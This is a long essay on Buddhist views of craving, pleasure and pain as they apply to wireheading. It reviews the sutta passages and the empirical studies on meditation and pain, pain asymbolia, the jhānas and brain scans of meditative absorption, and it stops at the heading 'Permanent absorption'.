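Māgaṇḍiya, a wanderer from another sect, thought the Buddha was a "destroyer of growth" because he taught people to restrain their senses. In *To Māgaṇḍiya*, the Buddha replies that he once had three palaces and every pleasure he wanted, but no longer envies people who live like that because he has found a greater delight.

He then describes a leper who holds his sores over a pit of glowing embers. The heat soothes the itching, so the leper finds it pleasant, but the more he does it, the fouler the wounds become. If a doctor cured him and two strong men then dragged him back to the embers, he would twist to get away. Māgaṇḍiya agrees that the fire was just as hot before the cure. The disease had impaired the man's senses, so he perceived something painful as pleasant. The Buddha says people who burn with craving make the same mistake about sense pleasures.

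It is easy to accept that many ordinary pleasures are largely relief. The first cigarette of the morning, for example, soothes a discomfort that earlier cigarettes caused. It is harder to accept that the pleasures are really painful, because how a feeling feels seems to be the one thing a person cannot be wrong about, and the Buddha himself allows that the leper gets a little enjoyment. The cured man's struggle shows that the embers would hurt him now, but not that they hurt him when he had leprosy.

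Not every pleasure relieves a discomfort. The smell of jasmine from a garden can please a passer-by who was not missing it. An electrode that produced real liking might work the same way, with no discomfort beforehand. The Buddha's other point, that indulgence makes craving grow, is a bigger problem for the wirehead. Robinson and Berridge found a similar pattern in addiction, where wanting increases but enjoyment does not.

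Later in the conversation, Māgaṇḍiya rubs his limbs and says that he already has the freedom from disease that the Buddha praises, because he is happy and nothing afflicts him. A wirehead could say the same. The Buddha compares him to a man blind from birth who proudly wears a greasy rag because somebody told him it was clean white cloth. If a doctor gave the man his sight, he would no longer delight in the rag and would regard the person who fooled him as an enemy. The comparison fits a wirehead who also believes something false, such as that the implant has made them free. It fits less well if the wirehead only wanted to feel good, because they got what they wanted and the blind man did not.

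### Craving in modern terms

Kaj Sotala, a Finnish writer on psychology and artificial intelligence, has restated the Buddhist account in terms of predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it is about to sense and tries to reduce any mismatch, either by revising the prediction or by acting to make it come true. Roughly, Sotala proposes that in craving the mind keeps expecting to feel good when the evidence contradicts this, and experiences the conflict as suffering.

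Sotala also argues that craving is really about feelings, even when it seems to be about outcomes. Someone who dreads the dentist can get rid of the dread by not thinking about their teeth, without making their teeth any healthier. Wireheading would do this on a larger scale, changing how a person feels without improving their circumstances. If he is right, strong craving would make a person more likely to choose the implant, so their eagerness would be poor evidence that it was good for them.

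Readers raised two objections to Sotala's theory. One pointed out that when each eye sees a different picture, the brain switches between incompatible interpretations without causing any suffering. Sotala agreed that this counted against the theory as he had described it. Another reader suspected that craving is just ordinary motivation strong enough to distort thinking. Sotala said that the two feel different in kind but allowed that the difference might be one of degree. If craving is only overly strong motivation, a surgeon might be able to turn it down without teaching the patient anything.

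Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking fits the Buddhist account in one important way. If the brain can produce liking without much wanting, a person could in principle enjoy something fully without grasping at it, as the trained disciple is supposed to.

Buddhist craving differs from Berridge's "wanting" in other ways. In dependent origination craving follows feeling, but Berridge's electrodes increased wanting in rats that showed no extra liking. Craving also includes the urge to be rid of something, and Buddhists think it rests on ignorance, which seems an unlikely cause of a rat's interest in sugar. An animal with no wanting at all would be apathetic, but the texts do not describe arahants that way. Framarin and Harris discuss the Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who held that the Buddha acts from compassion and that this is not desire in the usual sense, because it does not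 depend on any false belief. A drug that blocked dopamine would reduce motivation whether or not that motivation depended on a false belief.

### Would permanent pleasure end suffering?

The Buddhist argument against permanent pleasure has three premises:

1. Pleasant feeling activates greed in anyone who still has the tendency.
2. Greed makes it painful when a pleasure changes or ends.
3. All pleasure changes or ends.

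If all three are true, a person who gets pleasure and keeps the tendency will suffer for it sooner or later.

The claim that pleasure activates greed has exceptions, but few of them apply to the wirehead. The implant does not change its user's dispositions, so the user has no training to rely on, and the pleasure is too intense to go unnoticed, as faint everyday impressions do.

There is good evidence that greed makes loss painful in people. Dhammadinnā says that pleasant feeling is pleasant while it remains and painful when it perishes, and B-19 protested whenever the staff took his button away. But this effect is not universal, since one of Olds's rats pressed the lever only a few more times and went to sleep after he switched off the current.

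Buddhists defend the claim that all pleasure changes by pointing to what pleasure depends on. In a discourse that Nyanaponika translates, the Buddha asks how a pleasant feeling could be permanent when it depends on the body, which is not. In the *Sutta Pitaka*, he explains that he calls everything felt unsatisfactory because conditioned things are always changing and ceasing. Even the very long bliss of the gods is supposed to end. But if the implant works until its user dies instantly in their sleep, and no other life follows, nobody is left to mind that the pleasure has ended.

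The difficult case is a pleasure that never changes while there is someone to feel it. Some Buddhists would reply that every feeling lasts only a moment, so constant bliss is a rapid series of blissful moments. This does not help much, because people do not grieve over the end of each moment if they cannot notice it. Greed for such a pleasure would have to cause trouble in some way other than through loss.

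The user might want still more bliss, or worry about losing what they had. These states are usually unpleasant, but the implant by definition keeps every moment intensely pleasant, so it would have to remove their unpleasantness. The person would then grasp at their bliss and enjoy the grasping. Sotala's theory also suggests that they wouldn't suffer, because if suffering comes from a conflict between the expectation of feeling good and the evidence, someone who always feels good has no such conflict.

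Another possibility is that greed would have no effect while the implant worked but would grow stronger, since each moment of relishing feeds it. After thirty years the user would be far less able to cope with a flat battery than on the day of the operation. This is a serious objection to any implant that could fail. Similarly, when a man controls his blood pressure with tablets, his doctor cares about the underlying condition because he may run out of them. If he could never run out, curing him would matter much less.

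How much of the Buddhist objection remains depends on why pleasure is supposed to be bad. Framarin and Harris find two ways to reconcile the texts with hedonism. A Buddhist might hold that only some pleasures, such as those of meditation and generosity, are good in themselves, or that all pleasure is good in itself but much of it does more harm than good by stimulating craving. Someone who held the second view would have to withdraw the objection if pleasure caused no such harm. Framarin and Harris conclude that the texts are compatible with hedonism but don't require it, since their writers may never have asked what ultimately makes a life good.

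The argument from craving is therefore a strong empirical objection to any permanent pleasure that something could interrupt, including the pleasure from any implant that anyone is likely to build. If nothing could interrupt the pleasure, the argument would no longer give a reason to expect the user to suffer. Buddhists can still object that the user is not liberated, because Sāriputta defined nibbāna as the destruction of greed, hatred and delusion, and the user's greed remains. But this objection rests on the definition of liberation rather than a prediction of suffering, so it gives no reason for concern to a user who wanted only never to feel bad again.

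## Does meditation separate pain from suffering?

If suffering comes from how people respond to their feelings, someone who learns to respond differently should be able to feel pain but suffer much less from it. Several research groups have tested this part of the Buddhist account by applying heat or electric shocks to meditators.

### The two arrows

In Access to Insight's *Sallatha Sutta*, the Buddha says that a trained disciple and an untrained person both have pleasant, painful and neutral feelings. When the untrained person is in pain, he grieves, laments and beats his breast, and so feels a mental pain on top of the bodily one, as if someone had shot him with an arrow and then immediately shot him again. The trained disciple feels only the bodily pain.

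Suppose a woman wakes up with a bad back. The ache is the first arrow. The second is her anger that it has come back, her dread of the drive to work and her feeling that this always happens to her. Training is supposed to remove the anger and dread but not the ache. In another discourse the Buddha's own back aches, and he asks his attendant Ānanda to teach in his place so that he can rest.

Mindfulness teachers often quote the Buddha's simile of the two arrows, but seldom the passage that follows it. There he says that a person who resents his pain turns to sensual pleasure because he "does not discern any escape from painful feeling aside from sensual pleasure". In Nyanaponika's translation (also on Access to Insight), both the resentment and the enjoyment strengthen his underlying tendencies.

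This reads like a diagnosis of wireheading. Someone in pain turns to pleasure for relief, and an implant would be the most effective source of it. The Buddha objects that this person knows no other escape, though he does not deny that pleasure relieves pain. The disciple, by contrast, understands how feelings arise and end, what is attractive and dangerous about them, and how to be free of them. A hedonist could reply that one escape is enough if it always works. The diagnosis also doesn't cover people who are already comfortable and want to feel even better.

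### What pain ratings measure

Pain researchers usually ask people to rate both how intense a pain is and how unpleasant it is. The two ratings can vary separately, just as a neighbour's drumming can be equally loud on two evenings but bother you far more on the night before an exam. Intensity may seem to match the first arrow and unpleasantness the second.

Unpleasantness ratings match the second arrow only loosely, though, because Buddhists already count bodily pain as a painful feeling. Some of its unpleasantness therefore belongs to the first arrow, and the trained disciple still feels it, but without resentment or grief. If a meditator rates a burn as less unpleasant, the painful feeling itself may have become milder, as it might after an ordinary painkiller. Measures of dread, worry or aversion come closer to what the Buddha described, but fewer studies include them.

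### Experienced meditators

An early study found that Zen meditators felt less pain overall, with no clear separation between its intensity and its unpleasantness. Grant and Rainville (2009), in *Pain sensitivity and analgesic effects of mindful states in Zen meditators*, heated the calves of 13 Zen practitioners, each with more than 1,000 hours of practice, and 13 matched volunteers. The practitioners felt moderate pain at 49.9°C, compared with 48.2°C for the volunteers. When the practitioners observed the sensation without judging it, its intensity and unpleasantness fell by roughly similar amounts. Slower breathing explained part of the effect.

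In 2011 Grant and colleagues reported brain scans from an overlapping group. *The neural mechanisms of mindfulness-based pain relief*, a later review, describes weaker links between the regions that process pain and those that evaluate it, and practitioners with weaker links tolerated more pain. The abstract, which UC San Diego's *Fascinating New Article on Meditation and Pain* reproduces, compares Zen to "no appraisal" rather than "reappraisal". On this interpretation, practitioners stop evaluating the pain rather than talking themselves into a better view of it.

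Several studies have found a separation during open monitoring, in which meditators watch whatever arises without trying to change it. *Differential effects on pain intensity and unpleasantness of two meditation practices* (Perlman et al., 2010) found that long-term meditators rated painful heat as less unpleasant than novices did, but no less intense. This effect did not appear when they concentrated on a cross away from the heat, so distraction probably doesn't explain it.

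Gard and colleagues (2012) gave tenth-of-a-second shocks to the forearms of 17 mindfulness practitioners and 17 other people. While practising mindfulness, the meditators found the shocks 22 per cent less unpleasant and felt 29 per cent less anxiety beforehand. The other group showed neither effect. *Altered Neural Activity Associated with Mindfulness during Nociception*, which reviews this study and others like it, concludes that meditation lowers the unpleasantness of pain more consistently than its intensity.

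Antoine Lutz and colleagues recruited 14 people with at least 10,000 hours of practice in Tibetan traditions, and 14 novices who had practised for a week. They applied ten-second bursts of heat to each person's forearm, having first adjusted the heat until that person rated it eight out of ten. Land (2012), in *Meditation expertise changes experience of pain*, reports that the experts felt the heat as intensely as the novices, which is less striking given this adjustment, but found it less unpleasant. The difference in unpleasantness was unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001, according to *Mechanism of Action of Mindfulness-Based Interventions for Pain Relief*). The experts also had less activity before the heat in brain areas linked to anxiety, and more activity during it in areas that register what matters to a person at that moment.

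Zorn and colleagues, in *Mindfulness meditation is related to sensory‐affective uncoupling of pain* (2020), compared expert meditators with novices who had received two days' training. Participants were exposed to heat for either eight or sixteen seconds, without knowing which to expect. Open monitoring reduced unpleasantness but not intensity in both groups. The two ratings differed more in the experts, especially when the heat lasted longer. A related 2021 study, summarised in *Mind-body practices, interoception and pain*, suggests a possible reason. People who were better at standing back from their own thoughts found the heat less unpleasant, though no less intense.

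The largest difference comes from Wielgosz and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Signatures of Pain Modulation in Short-Term and Long-Term Mindfulness Training*. They applied twelve-second heat stimuli, half of them painful, to the wrists of 30 long-term meditators and 115 people who had never meditated, and asked for ratings from 0 to 20. The meditators rated the pain 1.6 points lower for intensity (0.54 standard deviations) and 3.6 points lower for unpleasantness (1.05 standard deviations). Yet the two groups did not differ on either of two brain measures of pain. Among the meditators, those who had spent more time on retreat reported less pain, but those who did more daily practice did not.

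### A test with monks and nuns

In *The Two Arrows of Pain* (2022), Nicolardi, Simione and colleagues set out to test the simile directly. They gave electric shocks to 12 Theravāda monastics from monasteries in England and Italy, who had meditated for an average of about 26,000 hours, and to 12 people with 50 to 250 hours of experience. An abbot helped write the instructions. After each shock, participants rated their pain, their urge to avoid it, and how much it felt like "my pain", all from 0 to 100.

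The monastics had higher pain thresholds than the less experienced group. But once the researchers had set each person's shock to a moderately painful level, meditating lowered aversion by 9 to 13 points in the less experienced group and by no more than 3 in the monastics, whose reduction was not statistically significant. The two groups also showed no significant overall difference in aversion. This counts against one possible explanation, that the monastics' training affects them all day and meditating adds little, because they should then have been less averse at rest. Among the monastics, those with more experience reported more pain.

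Nicolardi and colleagues suggest that monastics notice their mental states more accurately, so a monk might report brief aversion that a beginner would miss. This is plausible, but if better meditators report aversion more fully, low ratings cannot be good evidence for the simile either. The study also used a single pain rating that combined intensity with unpleasantness, so it could not show whether the monastics separated the two.

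One result does fit the simile. Among the monastics, stronger aversion after one shock predicted more pain from the next, and more pain predicted stronger aversion. Among the less experienced meditators, pain predicted aversion, but aversion did not predict pain.

Kolev, Malinowski and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Effects of Meditation States on Neural Pain Processing*, analysed electrical brain recordings from 19 long-term and 15 short-term meditators. Meditation didn't change the early sensory response to shocks but altered later stages linked to attention and evaluation, as would be expected if it worked on the second arrow. However, they drew on the same pool of data as Nicolardi, so this is not independent confirmation. In an earlier analysis, the group found that experienced meditators dampen the early sensory response even at rest, which suggests that long training also blunts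 the first arrow.

### A few days of training

In beginners, short meditation courses seem to reduce both the intensity of pain and its unpleasantness. *Disentangling self from pain*, by Riegner, Posey and colleagues, links this relief to weaker communication between the thalamus and a brain network involved in thinking about oneself. Intensity fell by 32 per cent and unpleasantness by 33 per cent, according to Neuroscience News' *Mindfulness Meditation Reduces Pain by Separating It From the Self*. The scans may show that the self was less involved, but because both ratings fell by about the same amount, they do not show that meditation relieved suffering while leaving the pain in place.

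Expectation could produce some of this relief. In 2015 Fadel Zeidan and colleagues compared mindfulness with a fake painkilling cream and with sham meditation, in which people breathed deeply and were told that they were meditating. Mindfulness reduced pain intensity by 27 per cent and unpleasantness by 44 per cent. The cream reduced them by 11 and 13 per cent, and the sham meditation by 9 and 24 per cent. Riegner, Zeidan and colleagues later pooled brain scans from two trials with 115 participants. Mindfulness reduced brain patterns associated with incoming pain signals and with negative emotion, while the cream reduced a different pattern associated with expectation. So mindfulness is probably more than a placebo, although *fMRI-based explanations for how meditation could modulate pain processing*, a review from May 2025, describes the matter as under debate.

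Researchers have also asked whether meditation relieves pain through the body's own opioids. If it does, a drug might be a close substitute. Zeidan's group gave some of 78 volunteers naloxone, which blocks opioids. *Endogenous opioids are not involved in meditation based pain relief* (2016) reports that the drug did not significantly change the relief. According to McGraw's *Study*, pain fell by 21 per cent in meditators who received salt water instead. Later results have been mixed. In a pooled analysis of 98 people, described in RheumNow's *Men and women process pain differently*, naloxone reduced the benefit in men but not in women. *Pain, mindfulness, and placebo* covers a study by May and colleagues in which naloxone increased the benefit among 32 experienced meditators.

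Mindfulness looks less effective when compared with a good alternative. Wielgosz and colleagues also randomly assigned beginners to an eight-week mindfulness course, a health course with similar group support and expectation of benefit, or a waiting list. The mindfulness course reduced unpleasantness no more than the health course did, and only the health course had a statistically significant advantage over the waiting list, although one brain measure of pain fell more after mindfulness. In *Waiting for pain*, a trial from January 2026, a ten-minute mindfulness recording did not reduce the intensity of a painful procedure, but instructing people to worry beforehand increased it. The effect of worrying supports the Buddha's claim that people make their own pain worse.

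### From a hot wrist to grief

Most of the studies of experienced meditators included fewer than 20 of them, and none randomly assigned people to spend years meditating, so the meditators may have differed from other people before they started. They may have been unusually calm, or have taken up meditation because pain bothered them more than it bothers most people. They also know what a good meditator is supposed to feel, and a monk who has taught the two arrows for twenty years may not want to report that pain made him suffer.

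Laboratory pain is also unusually easy to face calmly, because the participant has agreed to it, knows it will do no harm, and expects it to stop within seconds. Someone with pain from a tumour has none of these assurances, and much of their distress concerns what the pain means. For chronic pain, a 2016 meta-analysis by Hilton and colleagues, which Nicolardi and colleagues cite, found that mindfulness had only a small effect and that the studies' methods varied too much for firm conclusions. *Dynamic processes of mindfulness-based alterations in pain perception* notes that many such trials are small and lack active control groups or follow-up. Grief is even less like heat applied to the wrist, since a bereaved person may have nothing physically wrong with them.

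The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the simile, in which how much a pain bothers someone depends partly on their response to it. Experienced meditators are often bothered less, but the evidence does not show that anyone can remove the second arrow completely. Wielgosz found a difference that was large by the standards of psychology, but it was under four points on a scale of twenty.

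### Other ways to stop minding pain

Drugs, as well as long training, can change how much pain matters. Patients on morphine sometimes tell their doctors that the pain is still there but no longer bothers them, which sounds like losing the second arrow. Experiments do not always support these reports. In 1979 Richard Gracely and colleagues gave people fentanyl, a strong opioid, and shocked the pulp of their teeth. The drug reduced the intensity of the pain but not its unpleasantness, the opposite of what the patients' reports suggest. Opioids can also create craving, and their effect wears off.

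People with pain asymbolia come closer to feeling pain without distress. This rare condition follows brain damage, often to the insula, a fold of the cortex that helps register the state of the body. In 1988 Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six such patients, who could recognise pain but did not pull away from it or show the usual distress. They also did not react normally to threatening gestures. The philosopher Colin Klein argues that pain no longer bothers these patients because they have lost the ordinary capacity to care about their bodies.

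If Klein is right, asymbolia removes too much, because a patient who leaves a hand on a stove has lost both resentment of the pain and a reason to look after himself. When the Buddha's bad back hurt, he didn't resent the pain, but he still noticed it and had a reason to look after himself, so he lay down.

People with congenital insensitivity to pain are born unable to feel bodily pain, the first arrow. In 2006 James Cox and colleagues traced some cases to a gene needed for pain signals. Their search began with a boy in Pakistan who put knives through his arms for street audiences and died at about 14 after jumping from a roof. Other people with the condition had bitten their tongues or broken bones without noticing.

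People who cannot feel pain can still suffer. In 2005 Nicolas Danziger and Jean-Claude Willer described a 32-year-old woman who had felt no pain from burns and fractures. Three weeks after her younger brother died in a car accident, she had an intense headache, the only pain she had ever felt.

### A drug for the second arrow

A drug that removed only distress about pain would have to be more selective than morphine and less destructive than asymbolia. Something like it may be possible. In 2019 Gregory Corder and colleagues silenced a group of cells in the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, in mice. The mice still pulled their paws away from a painful touch by reflex, but did much less to tend their paws or escape. This is closer to asymbolia than to the calm of a disciple, and mice can't report whether they resent pain.

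Suppose chemists succeed in making the pill, and a woman with a burnt hand takes it. Her hand hurts and she puts it under the cold tap, but she is not upset. For this burn, the pill has had the same effect as the disciple's training. It might also help her a little more in Buddhist terms. The Buddha says that untrained people turn to pleasure to escape pain, and if she used to drink for that reason, she now has one less reason to drink.

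The pill would also have to work for as long as she needed it. Zorn and colleagues found that the expert meditators they studied kept some of the gap between pain's intensity and its unpleasantness even when they were not meditating, and a daily pill could match that. She might run out of pills, but someone who relies on meditation can also lose the ability, for example through dementia.

The scope of the change is harder for a pill to match. In the *Sallatha Sutta*, the disciple escapes the second arrow because he understands all three kinds of feeling, and in the closing verse desirable things do not charm his mind either. A pill that acted only on distress about pain would leave the woman's response to pleasure unchanged, so she could be calm about her burnt hand and still be hurt when nobody praised the soup.

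## Why is meditative absorption not liberation?

A meditator in absorption doesn't mind pain or crave praise, so absorption changes more than the imagined pill would. Of the states people can actually reach, it is the most serious rival to liberation. According to the early texts, the Buddha mastered its most refined forms before his awakening and decided they were not what he was looking for.

### What drops away at each step

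In *The Jhānas In Theravada Buddhist Meditation*, the Sri Lankan monk Henepola Gunaratana (1988) describes jhāna as total immersion of the mind in a single object, such as the breath. The meditator must first set aside five hindrances: sensual desire, ill will, dullness, restless worry and doubt. Four absorptions follow, then four formless attainments, which later commentators also called jhānas. At each step, the meditator lets go of the coarsest remaining element.

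| State | What the meditator experiences | What has dropped away |
|---|---|---|
| First absorption | Rapture and pleasure, with some deliberate thought | The five hindrances |
| Second absorption | Rapture and pleasure, with inner confidence | Deliberate thought |
| Third absorption | Pleasure, with equanimity | Rapture |
| Fourth absorption | Equanimity and clear mindfulness, neutral in feeling | Pleasure |
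| Boundless space | Space without limit | Perception of physical things |
| Boundless consciousness | Consciousness without limit | Perception of space |
| Nothingness | The absence of anything at all | Perception of boundless consciousness |
| Neither perception nor non-perception | Awareness too faint to call perception | Perception of nothingness |

Commentators distinguish rapture from pleasure with the example of a traveller in a desert. Rapture is his excitement when he sees a pool ahead, and pleasure is what he feels when he drinks and lies down in the shade. In the third absorption, pleasure continues without rapture.

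Buddhists regard each step as an improvement on the last, even though the strongest pleasure comes near the beginning and is gone by the fourth step. This order is odd from a hedonist's point of view, because someone who wanted only to feel good would stop at the third.

### Two teachers and a childhood memory

In the *Ariyapariyesana Sutta*, the Buddha recalls two teachers he studied under after leaving home. The first, Āḷāra Kālāma, taught the attainment of nothingness. He soon mastered it, and Āḷāra invited him to lead the community with him, but he left. The second, Uddaka Rāmaputta, taught the attainment of neither perception nor non-perception. When he reached that too, Uddaka offered him sole charge of the group, and he left again.

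The Buddha gives the same reason for leaving both teachers, that their teaching did not lead to dispassion, peace or awakening, but only to rebirth in a corresponding realm. He does not complain that the states were unpleasant or that the teachers were frauds. After his awakening they were the first people he thought of teaching, and he considered it a great loss that both had just died. Historians disagree about whether any of this happened, with Johannes Bronkhorst doubting it and Alexander Wynne defending it. But early Buddhists clearly believed that a person could reach the highest state of concentration available and still not be free.

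Gotama then starved himself, as he told Saccaka, until he remembered his boyhood absorption at a ploughing festival and wondered whether it might be the path to awakening. He had entered that absorption without a teacher or a technique, but it had not awakened him, and he had grown up to enjoy his three palaces.

On the night of his awakening, the Buddha went through the four absorptions, then turned his concentrated mind to how beings die and are reborn, and to how suffering arises and ends. He had not made this inquiry when he entered absorption as a boy. In this story, absorption prepares his mind for the inquiry that frees him.

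### A pleasure greater than a king's

The Buddha told his relative Mahānāma about an argument with some Jain ascetics, who believed that people reach happiness only through pain. If pleasure led to happiness, they said, King Bimbisāra would be closer to it than the Buddha, since the king lived more pleasantly. The Buddha asked whether the king could sit for seven days and nights, without moving or speaking, and feel nothing but pleasure. They admitted the king could not do it even for one day, and the Buddha said that he himself could do it for seven.

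This shows that absorption is a better pleasure than a king's, but not that it is more than a pleasure. By the same test, an implant that could sustain pleasure for longer would rank above both.

Mahānāma's difficulty gives a better reason to value absorption. He knew greed was bad for him and felt it anyway. The Buddha told him that sense pleasures will keep tempting even a person who understands their dangers, until that person finds a happiness that does not depend on them.

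In the *Laṭukikopama Sutta*, the Buddha tells the monk Udāyī that nobody should fear the pleasure of absorption, and he calls it the bliss of awakening. He then goes through the absorptions and formless attainments one at a time and says each is not enough.

His attendant Ānanda explains why to a householder named Dasama. A monk in the first absorption reflects that he produced this state by intention, and that anything produced this way will end. If he keeps that in mind, he can become fully liberated. Ānanda adds that ten other states can lead to liberation in the same way, and Dasama compares the eleven to the doors of a burning house, any of which will let a person out. On this account, absorption is valuable as a means to liberation, and someone who treated it as the goal would have misunderstood it.

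Absorption can also make people vain. In the *Sappurisa Sutta*, the Buddha describes a man who congratulates himself on reaching the first absorption when other monks have not. Elsewhere he describes a man who goes into the forest for heartwood and comes home with inner bark, which stands for concentration. The man is pleased with it and stops looking. In a companion discourse, the Buddha ranks absorption above the inner bark but still below heartwood.

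The *Brahmajāla Sutta* lists sixty-two mistaken views, five of which are about having reached nibbāna here and now. One is that nibbāna is found in sense pleasures, and each of the other four is that it is found in one of the four absorptions. But Gunaratana points out that the Buddha elsewhere uses the same phrase, "nibbāna here and now", for the absorptions with approval. Gunaratana takes this as a figure of speech. In those passages, the absorptions count as nibbāna only in a qualified sense, and the unqualified sense is reserved for the ending of greed, hatred and delusion. Absorption would then be to nibbāna roughly as remission is to a cure. A patient in remission may feel perfectly well, so feeling well does not show that they are cured.

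### Savouring the state or examining it

Two short, adjacent discourses in the canon describe the same four absorptions but differ in what the meditator does with them. In *Mental Absorption (1)*, he "savors that, longs for that, finds satisfaction through that". In Dhamma.gift's *Jhana Sutta*, he regards every feeling, perception and movement of thought in the state as impermanent, stressful, a disease, a cancer, an arrow and not a self.

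Suppose a woman has spent a blissful hour in absorption. She might think only about how to get back there tomorrow. Or she might notice that the calm depended on a quiet room, a comfortable back and sustained attention, that it faded when the dog barked, and that she could not make it last. The hour felt the same either way, but in the second case she has learned something that could help her cling less to other pleasures too. A device that supplied only the blissful hour would not teach her this.

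In both discourses, an ordinary person who savours absorption is reborn into a very long heavenly life and then falls to a bad one. In the first discourse, a disciple of the Buddha also savours absorption and reaches the same heaven, but he attains nibbāna there instead of falling, presumably because of what he already understands.

### Does anyone need absorption?

Buddhists disagree about whether a person can be liberated without absorption. The case for needing it is that the Buddha defines right concentration, one of the eight parts of the path, as the four absorptions. But the commentaries describe people who reach awakening by "dry insight", without first developing absorption. Gunaratana accepts that this path exists but thinks it is harder and less pleasant.

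Many teachers in the Vipassanā movement, which spread from Myanmar in the twentieth century, preferred the dry path. According to the magazine Asterisk, many of them regarded the jhānas as a hedonistic distraction. The commentaries offer a compromise: even a dry-insight meditator's concentration reaches the strength of absorption at the moment of awakening.

Neither side holds that absorption is sufficient for liberation. Some historians suspect that a few early Buddhists did, because certain passages describe liberation as the last in a series of ever deeper states of concentration. If so, their view did not prevail, since the later tradition makes insight decisive.

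The American monk Thanissaro, a translator of the Pali discourses, thinks people exaggerate the danger of attachment to absorption. In his talk *The Safety of Jhana* (2007), he points out that beginners are already attached to sensual pleasures, and that people steal and kill for those. "No one has yet killed anyone over the pleasures of concentration," he says. He also thinks some attachment is useful, just as a music student has to want to hear the instrument again to learn to play it. But he grants that the pleasure depends on conditions, and that someone who only wants to stay in it is like a person with resin on their hand, which sticks to everything.

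Absorption is probably as safe as Thanissaro believes, compared with ordinary life. Much of his argument would also apply to a free and harmless implant, since nobody would need to rob anyone to use it. The resin simile is the part that matters for wireheading, because a person who accepts permanent bliss by definition plans to remain in that state.

### Bliss in a week

The Buddhist warnings come from a time when absorption was rare. Asterisk cites a fifth-century manual, the *Visuddhimagga*, in which only one meditator in a hundred or a thousand succeeds at each stage. Jhourney, a San Francisco Bay Area company, now teaches the jhānas to beginners in about a week. *My Week at the Buzzy Meditation Retreat That Promises Bliss on Demand* (Bajekal, 2024) reports that more than 400 people had attended its retreats, which cost $1,100 or more, and that the company claims more than two-thirds of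 them entered jhāna.

In *Does meditation experience improve success with the jhanas?*, Nadia Asparouhova examined data that Jhourney had collected from 81 newcomers. Those who had meditated for years were no more likely to succeed than those who had hardly meditated. Either absorption is easier than monks supposed, or these people are reaching something milder. Tina Rasmussen, who teaches the jhānas, suggested the second when she told Bajekal that Jhourney's students have water and think it is steam. Another teacher, Shaila Catherine, requires long stretches without a single thought for a state to count as absorption. The method also doesn't work for everyone. *Jhana 0* is a first-person account of attending a Jhourney retreat and practising for a year without ever reaching an absorption.

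People who reach absorption do not always keep wanting it. Asparouhova, who also wrote the Asterisk article, reached the first absorption in her first hour of practice and compared it to MDMA. Two days later she found it sickly sweet. She was slipping into it without meaning to and wanted it to stop, although by the next day it had mellowed. Nick Cammarata, an AI researcher whose posts made the jhānas popular in Silicon Valley, told her that he rarely practises them any more and compared them to water, which is wonderful until you are no longer thirsty.

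In Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander notes that Cammarata often forgets that jhāna is an option. Alexander takes this as an extreme case of liking without wanting, the reverse of the wanting without liking that Berridge's electrodes produced in rats. Cammarata's experience counts against the fear, common among Buddhist critics of Jhourney, that quick bliss will produce "jhana junkies", and is consistent with Dhammadinnā's claim that greed does not underlie the pleasure of the first absorption.

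Some practitioners also say that absorption reduces craving for other things. Cammarata became less interested in casual sex once he had an easier source of pleasure, much as the Buddha told Mahānāma to expect. But the effect may be temporary, just as a man who has eaten can pass a bakery without temptation and still get hungry later. Researchers would have to follow people who had lost the ability to enter absorption to find out whether it ends craving or only satisfies it for a while.

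There are also reasons to discount these reports. Cammarata is a minor investor in Jhourney and describes himself as unusually happy to begin with. People with a good story are more likely to tell it. One woman told Bajekal that she spent about a month in intense alarm after an online retreat, and that fellow meditators discouraged her from speaking out because it might damage the company. Richard Davidson, a neuroscientist who has studied meditators for decades, said that without real scientific evidence "we have no idea" whether the practice benefits people.

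### Looking for bliss in the brain

If absorption worked like an electrode, it might activate the same parts of the brain. *Case Study of Ecstatic Meditation* (Hagerty, Isaacs and colleagues, 2013) reports brain scans of a man with about 6,000 hours of practice as he went from rest through the second, third and fourth absorptions to boundless space. The scans exclude the first absorption because it made his head move too much. Activity in his nucleus accumbens, where the German patient had his electrode, rose steeply in the second absorption. It fell almost to its resting level in the third, and below that in boundless space. The areas that control movement were less active than at rest, so he was probably not producing the pleasure by rocking slightly.

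The man compared the second absorption to opening a birthday present and finding exactly what he had wished for, yet the activity in his reward system was only moderate. Hagerty and colleagues suggest that a modest signal feels stronger when most of the cortex is quiet. They add that jhāna meditators report needing less effort over time and having no withdrawal when they stop. If that is right, absorption avoids tolerance and withdrawal, two of the main problems with drugs.

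But the finding about the nucleus accumbens comes from one scan of one man, and a later study did not reproduce it. Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Intensive whole-brain 7T MRI case study of volitional control of brain activity*, recorded 27 meditation runs by a teacher with about 23,000 hours of practice. In the first absorption, local activity in the core of his nucleus accumbens was lower than when he counted backwards or recalled recent events. The two studies used different measures and examined different absorptions, so both results may be right. The later study's comparison was also flawed because the teacher slipped into meditation while he was supposed to be counting, which would be hard to avoid with such an expert.

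Matthew Sacchet's group at Harvard, which ran that study, has since published several more on a single very experienced meditator, apparently the same man. *Dynamic brain states underlying advanced concentrative absorption meditation* (Treves, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also used 27 runs from one person, and *Multimodal neurophenomenology of advanced concentration absorption meditation* (Chowdhury, Bianciardi and colleagues) combined scans and electrical recordings from a practitioner with over 23,000 hours of practice. Such studies can describe one brain in detail, but more studies of the same person do not show that other people's brains do the same.

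In November 2025, the group published its first study of many people, *The neuroscience of highly stable, positive, and refined states of consciousness* (Yang, Potash and colleagues, 2025). The researchers scanned 20 meditators, who averaged about 20,500 hours of practice. Frontal areas involved in planning and inner speech became less active, and sensory areas towards the back became more active. The orbitofrontal cortex, which helps to register how rewarding something is, was less active than during ordinary tasks, although part of it had been more active in Hagerty's meditator. The researchers also compared their scans with brain maps from earlier research and found a poor match with those for fear, stress and autobiographical memory. They interpret this as a reduction in processes related to suffering. They may be right, but this comparison doesn't directly measure how stressed the meditators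 were.

Absorption is not a kind of sleep, either. In *Meditative absorption shifts brain dynamics toward criticality*, Mago, Brahinsky and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of ten meditators on retreat while playing them repeating patterns of vowels. When a vowel broke the pattern, the meditators' brains reacted more strongly during absorption than during ordinary mindfulness of breathing. This was the opposite of what the researchers expected, and it happened even though the meditators reported that their senses were fading.

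These experiments can show what happens during absorption, but none of the researchers tested whether people crave less afterward, which is how liberation is supposed to differ from absorption.

### Permanent absorption

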